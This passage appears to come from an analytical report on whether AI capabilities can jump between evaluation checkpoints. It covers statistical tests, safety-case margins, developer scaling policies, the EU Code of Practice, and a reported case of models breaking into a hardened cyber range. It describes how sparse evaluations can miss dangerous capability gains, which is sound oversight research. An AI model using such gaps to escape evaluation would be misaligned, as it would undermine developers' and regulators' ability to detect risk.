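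| Design | Standard error | Limit on the largest rise | Highest limit when all 19 must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2.2 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| Same questions, 25% flip | 1.6 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| Same questions, 10% flip | 1.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Same questions, 10% flip, checkpoint noise of 1 point | 1.7 | 8.8 | 10.8 |

Pairing the questions usually lowers the largest observed rise as well. With a standard error of 2.2 points, the largest of 19 differences would average about 4 points even if the model learned nothing.

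Whether to treat variation between checkpoints as noise depends on the research question. A brief high score is noise in a study of lasting learning, but it matters in a study of whether the model ever had a dangerous skill, because the model was more capable at that step.

Temporary spikes also break the assumption that the score never falls. A weaker assumption is that the true score never drops more than d points below any earlier value. The score inside a gap can then be at most d points above its value at the end of the gap and at most d points below its value at the start. A jump inside the gap is therefore at most the rise across it plus 2d. With d = 2, the limit increases from 9.6 points to 13.6. Saving closely spaced checkpoints for short periods can help estimate d, but they could easily miss a rare large spike.

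### Tests for "relevant" changes

Statisticians have also developed tests for changes large enough to matter, which they call relevant changes. Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, test whether a series ever moves more than Δ from its average over an earlier period. For example, the test could check whether temperatures have risen more than 1.5 degrees above their pre-industrial average. It compares the earlier average with averages over later windows of many lengths, because short windows can catch brief departures and long ones reduce the noise.

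The null hypothesis is that the largest departure is at most a threshold Δ, so rejecting it shows that a relevant change occurred. Failing to reject it doesn't show that no relevant change occurred, and the test often fails to reject when there was one. In one simulation with 200 observations, the true departure was 13% above Δ, and the better of the two tests detected it only 5.5% of the time.

A failure to reject can be misleading, as their data from Australian weather stations show. They tested whether July minimum temperatures at Boulia had moved more than 1 degree from their average for the years up to 1950. An older method, from *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?* (Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs, 2020), gave a p-value of 0.73, while the new one gave 0.008. It would have been wrong to take the first result as evidence of a stable climate.

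These tests also measure how far a score has moved from a reference value, rather than how fast it moved. A score that climbs 30 points over a whole run eventually moves more than 10 points from its starting level, however slowly it climbs. *Testing for Stable Intervals in Non-Stationary Time Series* (2026) comes closer to what we need because it extends the approach to the slope of the curve. But a curve with a true jump has no slope at the jump, so the method assumes that this most extreme case doesn't occur.

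| Test | What rejecting the null shows | What it assumes about the true curve |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence test on neighbouring checkpoints | No rise between them reaches the margin | Nothing, unless the claim covers the steps in between |
| Bücher and colleagues | The curve moved more than Δ from its benchmark | It is twice differentiable, its second derivative changes at a limited rate, and it has a regular shape near its extremes |
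| Bastian and Dette | The curve moved more than Δ from its benchmark | Its slope is limited, except at a finite number of jumps |
| *Testing for Stable Intervals in Non-Stationary Time Series* | The slope exceeded Δ somewhere | It has a slope everywhere |

*Gradual changes in functional time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2024) deals with series of whole curves and also requires a smooth second derivative over time. Wu and Zhou (2019) look for jumps in an otherwise smooth trend in *Multiscale Jump Testing and Estimation Under Complex Temporal Dynamics*, which is closer to the question about training runs. But their guarantee of finding the jumps holds only as the number of observations grows without limit.

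*Pivotal tests for relevant differences in the second order dynamics* (2020) points out that swapping the two hypotheses turns a test for relevant changes into an equivalence test. *SCoRE Sets* (2023) shows that, for whole curves, the equivalence test needs weaker assumptions than the test for relevant changes. Both tests still need an accurate estimate of the entire curve. Bastian and Dette used at least 200 observations in their simulations and averaged over windows of at least 20, so a run with 20 checkpoints is far too short for their method.

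### What no finite grid can exclude

Without an assumption about how the score behaves between checkpoints, no number of checkpoints can rule out a jump. Suppose there are checkpoints at steps 5,000 and 6,000. Any smooth curve has the same score at every checkpoint as a copy with a 50-point spike that starts after step 5,000 and disappears before step 6,000. A test based on those scores therefore has the same chance of concluding that there was no jump in either case. If it reaches that conclusion at most 5% of the time for the curve with the spike, it also does so at most 5% of the time for the smooth curve, so it is useless for showing that no jump occurred.

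*On Nonparametric Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2015) proves a similar result for a popular method in economics. To measure the effect of summer school, for example, economists may compare pupils just above and just below the test score that determines who attends. A jump in outcomes at the cut-off suggests that summer school had an effect. But a continuous curve can rise so steeply near the cut-off that it looks just like a jump. Without further restrictions, no test can detect a real jump more often than it raises a false alarm.

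Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, explain that the problem disappears if researchers limit how fast the curve can vary on either side of the cut-off. But they also found in simulations that the usual test can still give too many false positives under sensible limits. Researchers therefore need a method that uses the limit directly, rather than a standard test run after assuming one.

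Finite data can still show that a score rose quickly. Work by Donoho shows that in some problems of this kind, data can support a lower limit but not an upper one. Similarly, two checkpoints can establish a minimum for how much a score rose in some shorter window between them, but not a maximum.

Suppose the score can't change by more than r points per step. Between two checkpoints with equal scores, g steps apart, the tallest possible spike climbs for half the gap and falls for the other half, reaching a height of rg/2. With r = 0.02 and a gap of 1,000 steps, that is 10 points. The same assumption limits any jump within 100 steps to 2 points, whatever the checkpoints show, so the conclusion that no larger jump occurred depends on the evidence for r.

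### What could justify a limit on the rate of change

The most direct evidence comes from replaying training between existing checkpoints and saving new ones more often. Replaying some randomly chosen gaps, as well as those where the score rose, may catch a spike that appeared and vanished between checkpoints. If a researcher replays 20 randomly chosen gaps out of the 153 between Pythia's checkpoints and finds no jump, she can be 95% confident that at most 19 of the 153 contain one. This assumes that the replays match the original run and that the new checkpoints are close enough together to catch a jump. A bound of 19 gaps is still high if one jump is enough to cause harm.

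Repeating the run with different seeds helps if the onset varies between runs by more than the gap between checkpoints, because the checkpoints then catch the rise at different points. If a rise takes 300 steps and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, there is only a 3% chance that the checkpoints miss it in all ten of ten runs. Intermediate scores in most of the runs would suggest that the rise is usually slow. A ten-step spike would still fall between checkpoints in all ten runs about 90% of the time, and a flaw in the shared data or training code could affect every seed.

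Internal measurements are less direct evidence. A progress measure that changes steadily gives some reason to expect the score to do the same, but in grokking the score jumps while such measures change steadily. Internal measurements taken at the same sparse checkpoints also miss whatever happened between them.

We can sometimes use theory to bound how far the score could have moved in one step, without extra checkpoints. Training programs often cap the size of each update, which in principle also caps the change in score. To calculate that bound, we would also need to know how sensitive the score is to the weights, and worst-case estimates for large networks are usually far too high to be useful.

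The formula for exact match gives another theoretical limit: the score on a ten-token answer can't rise more than ten times as fast as per-token accuracy. This limit can fail if some answers improve while others get worse. For example, if 20% of answers gain their last missing token while another 20%, already wrong, each lose a correct token, exact match rises by 20 points but per-token accuracy doesn't change.

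### How many tasks the finding covers

Even perfect evidence about one task is weak evidence about others. But if a researcher samples 60 tasks independently and none jumps, she can calculate an upper limit on the share of all such tasks that do. If that share is p, the chance of finding no jump in 60 tasks is (1 − p)^60. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, which is therefore the 95% upper limit. A pool of 1,000 dangerous skills sampled this way could still contain as many as 49 that jump.

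This calculation assumes that her method would detect every jump. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit rises to 6.1%. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 60 tasks come from 12 families, and all tasks in a family rise together, she has only 12 observations, and the limit on the share of families that jump is 22%.

The statistical limit applies only to tasks like those in the sample, and researchers tend to test skills they have already thought of and know how to score. A limit calculated from exam questions doesn't apply to long cyberattacks, even if the model learns to do both in the same training run.

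Neither the limit on a jump nor the limit on the share of tasks applies to a larger model without further evidence, because sixty smooth tasks from one run are evidence about only that run of that model. New training data can also make a skill appear faster, for example by requiring that skill more often.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can also change the shape of the learning curve. In a simple version with a single yes-or-no choice, the average push towards the correct answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of choosing it. The push is about 250 times stronger at p = 50% than at p = 0.1%. Under reinforcement learning, a skill that improved steadily in earlier training could therefore barely improve for a long time and then improve quickly.

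### A published finding of "no jump"

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two sudden changes and one change without a jump in the training of Pythia-1.4B. The researchers tracked the model's internal representation of a document from layer to layer using two numbers, one for how well it distinguishes the document from others and one for how many directions its tokens vary in. In trained models, these numbers settle into a small region, which the researchers call the working phase, but in most untrained models the numbers drift away from it.

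The researchers tracked three quantities over training. The share of deep-layer representations in the working phase and the inertia coefficient both changed sharply between steps 256 and 512, and Pythia has no public checkpoint between those steps. The inertia coefficient measures how much the movement in one layer carries over to the next. The third quantity, the contraction rate, is positive when nearby paths through the layers move closer together. It was about zero early on and then became positive, and the researchers describe this change as happening without such a jump.

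But they measured the contraction rate more coarsely than the other two quantities. They used 19 of the 154 public checkpoints and pooled them into six bins because a single checkpoint gave too noisy an estimate of it.

| Steps in the bin | Checkpoints pooled | Public checkpoints in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 64–256 | 3 | 3 |
| 512–1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000–24,000 | 8 | 23 |
| 32,000–64,000 | 3 | 33 |
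| 96,000–143,000 | 2 | 48 |

A jump inside any of the larger bins could have gone undetected. Suppose the contraction rate doubled at step 7,000. Four of the fourth bin's eight checkpoints come before that step and four come after. The pooled estimate would probably fall between the old and new values, so the sudden change would look like a gradual rise across three bins. A temporary spike at one of the eight checkpoints might barely affect the estimate, because the method uses medians, which are insensitive to a few unusual values.

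Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with other bins and again saw no jump. One version used a bin for each tenfold increase in steps, which put steps 128, 256 and 512 together. That version can't show whether the contraction rate jumped between steps 256 and 512, as the other two quantities did. The original bins and a version with narrower bins separate those steps, so they are better evidence against a large jump there.

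It's unclear how large a jump the study could have ruled out, because the researchers reported uncertainty intervals but no equivalence margin. In their comparison of separate groups of models, the contraction rate differed by only 0.033 between untrained models (−0.022) and trained ones (0.011). The interval for the trained group alone, which covers the middle 68% of resampled estimates, was 0.025 wide.

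We also can't assume here that a quantity never falls. At step 0, 89% of the deep-layer representations were in the working phase. By step 256, almost none were, and by step 512 most were again. A study with no checkpoints between steps 0 and 512 would have missed both the fall and the recovery.

Researchers could use the public checkpoints to better test the later part of the run. By measuring far more than the 96 documents used in the study, they should be able to estimate the contraction rate at each checkpoint separately. They could then report an upper limit on the change between neighbouring checkpoints. For the interval from step 256 to step 512, they would have to retrain the model and save checkpoints more often.

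### Evidence from weakest to strongest

1. A search finds no change point, but nobody knows how often it would have found a real jump.
2. A search finds no change point, and simulations show that it would usually have found a jump of the stated size, including one that falls between checkpoints.
3. An equivalence test rules out a rise of the stated size between neighbouring checkpoints, but nobody has checked whether the score can rise and fall in between.
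4. An equivalence test rules out such a rise, and short bursts of dense checkpoints suggest that any temporary falls are small.
5. Exact replays with dense checkpoints show no jump in the gaps with the largest rises or in a random sample of the others.
6. Dense scores throughout the run, at intervals much shorter than the window of concern, rule out a jump of the stated size on one task.
7. Dense scores throughout several independent runs rule out such a jump on every task in a large random sample, using a metric close to the harm in question.

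## What a safety case can rest on the finding

A developer who evaluates a model only occasionally has to argue that it stays safe in between. Suppose she would consider a model dangerous if it succeeded at 50% or more of a set of simulated cyberattacks. Her argument might run as follows:

1. At the latest evaluation, the model succeeded at far fewer than 50% of the attacks.
2. The next evaluation will take place after a stated amount of further training.
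3. The success rate can't climb the remaining distance during that training.
4. The model will therefore still be below the danger level at the next evaluation, and the developer can stop there if it has come too close.

The claim about the remaining distance is the no-jump premise. The developer can measure the current success rate and controls the schedule, but the premise is about training that hasn't happened yet, so she has to support it with evidence from earlier runs. Some of her conclusions don't depend on the premise.

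| Claim | Does it need the no-jump premise? |
|---|---|
| The model was below the danger level when she tested it | No |
| The released model is below the danger level | No, if she tested the same weights that she releases |
| The model never crossed the danger level between two evaluations | Yes |
| Training can safely continue until the next evaluation | Yes |
| The next, larger model will also be below the danger level | Yes, but for jumps over model size |

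A developer who worries only about misuse by the public could test the final weights before release and would not need the premise. Other risks start earlier, as *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) points out. Someone could steal the weights during training, and a model that can act on its own might do something unexpected even in a controlled setting.

### A smooth rise that crosses the danger level

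Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data, so doubling both the amount of computation and the efficiency of training quadruples it. Suppose a model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) grow sixfold with each fourfold increase in effective compute. One such increase would raise a 20% success rate (odds of 0.25) to 60% (odds of 1.5). The success rate plotted against the logarithm of effective compute is a smooth logistic curve, yet a developer who evaluates at every fourfold increase would see a safe model at one evaluation and a dangerous one at the next.

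If she evaluates at every doubling instead, the odds grow by a factor of √6, or about 2.45, each time, and she gets a reading of 38% in between. The extra reading helps only if she stops there, because the model is still below the danger level at 38%, but one more doubling takes it to 60%.

| Growth in effective compute between evaluations | Next score after 20% | Largest rise from any starting score | Highest score from which she can safely continue |
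|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 60% | 42 points | 14% |
| 2× | 38% | 22 points | 29% |
| 1.41× | 28% | 11 points | 39% |

So the safety case needs a limit on the rise per interval and a margin larger than that limit:

upper limit on the current score + upper limit on the rise < danger level

Smoothness alone doesn't limit how much a score can rise between checkpoints, because a continuous curve can be arbitrarily steep. A discontinuous curve can also be safe if the margin is large enough. With a margin of 20 points, a true jump of 5 points in a single step is safe as long as the score rises by less than 15 points over the rest of the interval.

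A developer who knows less about the curve needs a larger margin. With fourfold intervals, a developer who knows the whole curve can continue from 14%, but one who knows only that no interval contains a rise of more than 42 points has to stop above 8%.

Those figures are true success rates, which she can only estimate. With 100 independent tasks, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 14% only if the model completes 8 or fewer. With evaluations at every doubling, she can accept up to 21 successes. If she is also 95% confident in her limit on the rise, the chance that both limits hold could be as low as 90%.

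Evaluations also take time. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that it takes a few days to a couple of weeks to test whether a model near a threshold of concern can remove the main obstacles to an attack. In a 100-day training run at constant speed, two consecutive doublings fall on days 25 and 50. Suppose the model scores 20% at the first and 38% at the second. If training continues while evaluators spend two weeks on the day-50 checkpoint, the model will be at about 46% by the time anyone sees the 38% result.

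If a developer evaluates a model each time training compute grows by a fixed multiple, the evaluations are log-spaced. For example, if the multiple is four and the last evaluation falls on day 100, the one before it falls on day 25, so three-quarters of the run passes without an evaluation.

### Matching the finding to the interval

A finding that earlier runs contained no jump is useful only if jumps were measured over a window as long as the interval between evaluations. If dense checkpoints show that a score never rose by more than 5 points within 1,000 steps, but evaluations are 10,000 steps apart, the score could still rise by 50 points between them. Pythia's last fourfold increase in training runs from about step 36,000 to step 143,000. Even a limit of 1 point per 1,000 steps would rule nothing out over that interval, because it would allow a rise of more than 100 points.

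The researcher can get a better answer from the same dense checkpoints by measuring how much the score rose between each checkpoint and the one at four times as many training steps. The largest of these rises, with an allowance for noise, is the limit the safety case needs, at least for those tasks in those runs.

The finding can also count against a safety case. If a dangerous skill went from 5% to 80% within a few hundred steps in earlier runs, no realistic checkpoint schedule would reliably include a measurement between those levels. The developer would have to base the safety case on something else, such as safeguards strong enough for a model that already has the skill.

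### What developers and regulators assume

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps. This assumption lets the researchers prepare for the capabilities they can foresee instead of for arbitrarily powerful models. It allows for sudden improvements as long as these are rare, confined to narrow skills, and not so large that a model goes from completely incapable to reliably capable at once.

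By that standard, a rise from 20% to 60% between evaluations is acceptable, although it crosses the danger level in the example above. The researchers accept this because the harms they worry about involve complex plans, which require reliable performance. This is less reassuring when an attacker can easily retry. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A suitable danger level therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

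Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, are much more sceptical. They discuss plans in which developers watch for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones. Such a plan works only if the compute gap between precursor and dangerous capabilities is large enough, and evaluations frequent enough, for someone to notice the precursor in time. They argue that nobody can predict the size of this gap, or even that it exists, since one underlying change might produce both capabilities together. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, to have outside experts review the justifications, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

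Barnett and Thiergart's demand for disclosure seems right whatever one thinks of their premise, because an outsider can't check a margin that nobody has stated. Their claim that no developer can robustly justify the margin is harder to assess. Dense checkpoints could justify a limit on the rise of one skill in one kind of training run, but not for skills nobody has thought to test, which are part of Barnett and Thiergart's concern.

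Anthropic's early scaling policies included both an evaluation interval and a margin, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how these changed. In October 2024, the company set comprehensive assessments for every fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. The time limit had been three months, but Anthropic lengthened it because teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones.

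The same revision dropped a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and dangerous ones. On the logistic curve above, a model with a 9% success rate would need six times as much effective compute to reach the 50% danger level. If models were evaluated at every fourfold increase, the buffer would leave room for a further 1.5-fold increase to cover delays. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

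In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale", though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The assumption that capabilities won't jump is a poor excuse for the missing buffer, because a developer needs the buffer against smooth growth as well.

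Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, no longer sets an evaluation interval in compute. Anthropic now commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These deadlines for publication don't limit how much training can take place between tests, and the 30 days start only once Anthropic has recognised the greater risk.

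The final step of the argument, in which the developer stops if the model has come too close, has also weakened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, says that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.4 commits it to delays only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors in highly capable models, though it remains free to pause in others.

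The Frontier Model Forum advises earlier and more thorough testing when a model improves by a large amount. It observes that developers who increase capabilities in small, planned steps, or monitor them carefully, typically face fewer surprises. It also describes leading indicators, quick automated tests run during training that show whether a model needs closer study. If these show only small, predictable gains, the developer can keep to the standard schedule. This works for a dangerous skill only if the indicators change when the skill does, and the Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict real-world capabilities from benchmark gains.

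The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring the whole calculation. Signatories conduct lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as a given amount of time or training compute. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they include a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment and for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. They also have to list the foreseeable conditions in which their justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

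An unexpectedly large rise between two trigger points would fit naturally on that list. Signatories generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if a model's capabilities change materially. But the Code doesn't specify the distance between trigger points or the size of the margin. A signatory could formally meet these requirements with widely spaced trigger points and a small margin unless the regulator asks whether the margin is large enough for that spacing.

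### The evidence for continuity

The evidence for continuity is fairly good for broad measures of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Owen, who could predict overall scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 points across a tenfold increase in compute. Gadre and others predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Ruan and others found that a single measure of general competence, extracted from eight benchmarks, rises smoothly over five orders of magnitude of compute.

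The DeepMind researchers also give a reason to expect this. When thousands of people work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems. If every part is necessary, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can substitute for one another, progress is the sum of many contributions, whose ups and downs partly cancel out. Grace and others searched the history of technology for sudden leaps and found several that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress, but concluded that such leaps are uncommon.

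This explains why a whole field tends to advance steadily, but it is less relevant to a single training run, where no one is dividing up the problem. The error of up to 20 points is also too large to ignore. If a developer predicts a score of 35% and sets her danger level at 50%, the actual score could be as high as 55%.

The DeepMind researchers accept that narrow skills are less predictable. They searched the literature for tasks on which models had gone from chance to above 90% in one step and found only a few. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. In both cases, compute had grown about tenfold or more, and new models rarely have that much more compute than existing ones.

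Smaller increases in compute between evaluations would help, but perhaps not enough. If a success rate follows a logistic curve from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in compute, its odds grow about 14-fold with each fourfold increase, so the rate can rise by as much as 58 percentage points between evaluations spaced fourfold apart.

Small chances of a jump also add up across skills and evaluations. Suppose each of 20 dangerous skills has a 1% chance of jumping in any interval between evaluations, independently of the others. Over five intervals, the chance of at least one jump is 63%. A safety case that covers all 20 skills needs much stronger evidence than a case about one.

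The DeepMind researchers reply that a jump in one narrow skill does limited damage, because other skills then become the bottleneck. This argument holds when a model lacks several skills, but is much weaker when it lacks only one. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at nine of them and 5% at the last, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. If the last skill jumps to 95%, the attack works 60% of the time, though the model's average score over the ten skills rises by only 9 points. Developers who test for bottlenecks should look hardest for jumps in whichever skill most limits the model.

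A model can gain abilities without further training. The DeepMind researchers warn that someone outside the company could discover a better way to prompt a model or connect it to tools, suddenly giving users abilities that nobody had tested for safety. This could happen even if the training curve were perfectly smooth, so the margin at release has to allow for it.

On balance, the evidence supports a limit on how fast general competence rises over moderate increases in compute. But a safety case usually concerns a particular dangerous skill, so the developer needs either evidence about that skill or a margin wide enough to cover the sharp rises seen in narrow skills elsewhere.

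### Continuity in compute and in calendar time

Even if capabilities rise smoothly with effective compute, they can rise suddenly in calendar time, because compute and research effort can accelerate. DeepMind's assumption explicitly excludes calendar time for this reason. If AI systems take over much of AI research, compute and research effort could grow much faster, and the assumption would still hold.

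Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives the example that if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth a year. (The trends that DeepMind cites, fourfold annual growth in training compute and a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every eight months, imply normal growth of about 11-fold.) Suppose the odds of success again grow sixfold with each fourfold increase in compute, and a developer evaluates a new model every six months.

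| Pace | Growth in effective compute in six months | Next score after 20% | Time for a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (9× a year) | 3× | 51% | 7.6 months |
| Doubled (81× a year) | 9× | 81% | 3.8 months |

A schedule set in calendar time gives less protection when progress speeds up. A schedule set in effective compute adjusts automatically, but it leaves the developer less time to respond. If a new safeguard takes six months to build and effective compute quadruples in less time than that, the developer would have to start building it more than one fourfold increase in compute before the model needs it.

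*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes using AI systems to speed up safety work as well, so that preparation keeps pace with capabilities. This could work for automated tests, but it's less convincing for steps that depend on people, such as expert reviews, trials with human participants, and agreement among companies and governments.

### The Zero Energy result

A recent example comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. It is the institute's hardest so far, with strong defences and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

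Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive wrote that they had expected it to hold for much longer. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

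The underlying ability may have improved gradually even if the model went from failing every run to succeeding in every run. If a run fails whenever any of its steps does, scoring whole runs makes gradual improvement look more abrupt, just as exact match does. With 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 85% of the time succeeds in 4% of runs, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time succeeds in 90%.

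A time limit also acts as a pass mark. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed most of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed at least half. The results would have suggested a jump between the two models, when in fact both solved the range every time and GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast.

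The success rates are also uncertain. Eleven successes in 11 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 76%. If Sol made ten attempts and failed them all, its true rate could still be as high as 26%. The true rise might have been about 50 percentage points rather than 100. That is still a large rise between two releases. But we can't tell from three finished models whether it happened within a few training steps or over months of development, or which of the many differences between the models caused it.

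Results from graded tests are less extreme. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several sets of hacking challenges.

| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5× |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4× |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1× |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |
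| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% | 3.9× |

Sol clearly had some of the relevant ability, even though it scored zero on Zero Energy. If its true success rate there was near the 26% limit, a 10.5-fold increase in the odds of success would raise the rate to 79%, just enough to be compatible with GPT-6 Astra's perfect record. If its true rate was 1%, the odds would have to increase more than 300-fold for the rate to reach 76%. The published results fit both cases.

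Models can solve a cyber range on some attempts and fail on others. On one of two earlier, easier ranges, the AI Security Institute recorded 6 successes in 10 attempts for a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. On the other, the same version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10. These results make it more plausible that a model between Sol and GPT-6 Astra would have solved Zero Energy some of the time, though they don't show how narrow that intermediate stage would have been.

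Risk managers have to act before anyone settles whether a model learned smoothly or abruptly. The choice of safeguards depends on what the model can do now. A model that breaks into a hardened network in 11 runs out of 11 needs the same safeguards however quickly it learned. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the model having reached Critical, its label for models that can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. It had rated Sol lower, at High. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

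How the ability arose matters for planning the next evaluation. If it jumped, even frequent tests might give no warning, so the developer should have strong safeguards in place before training starts. If it rose smoothly but the pass mark didn't show the rise, graded tests at shorter intervals could give some warning. Since these results don't show which happened, the developer should prepare for a jump while developing the graded tests. Those tests also need to be harder than Zero Energy, because a model that always succeeds can improve only in speed and cost.
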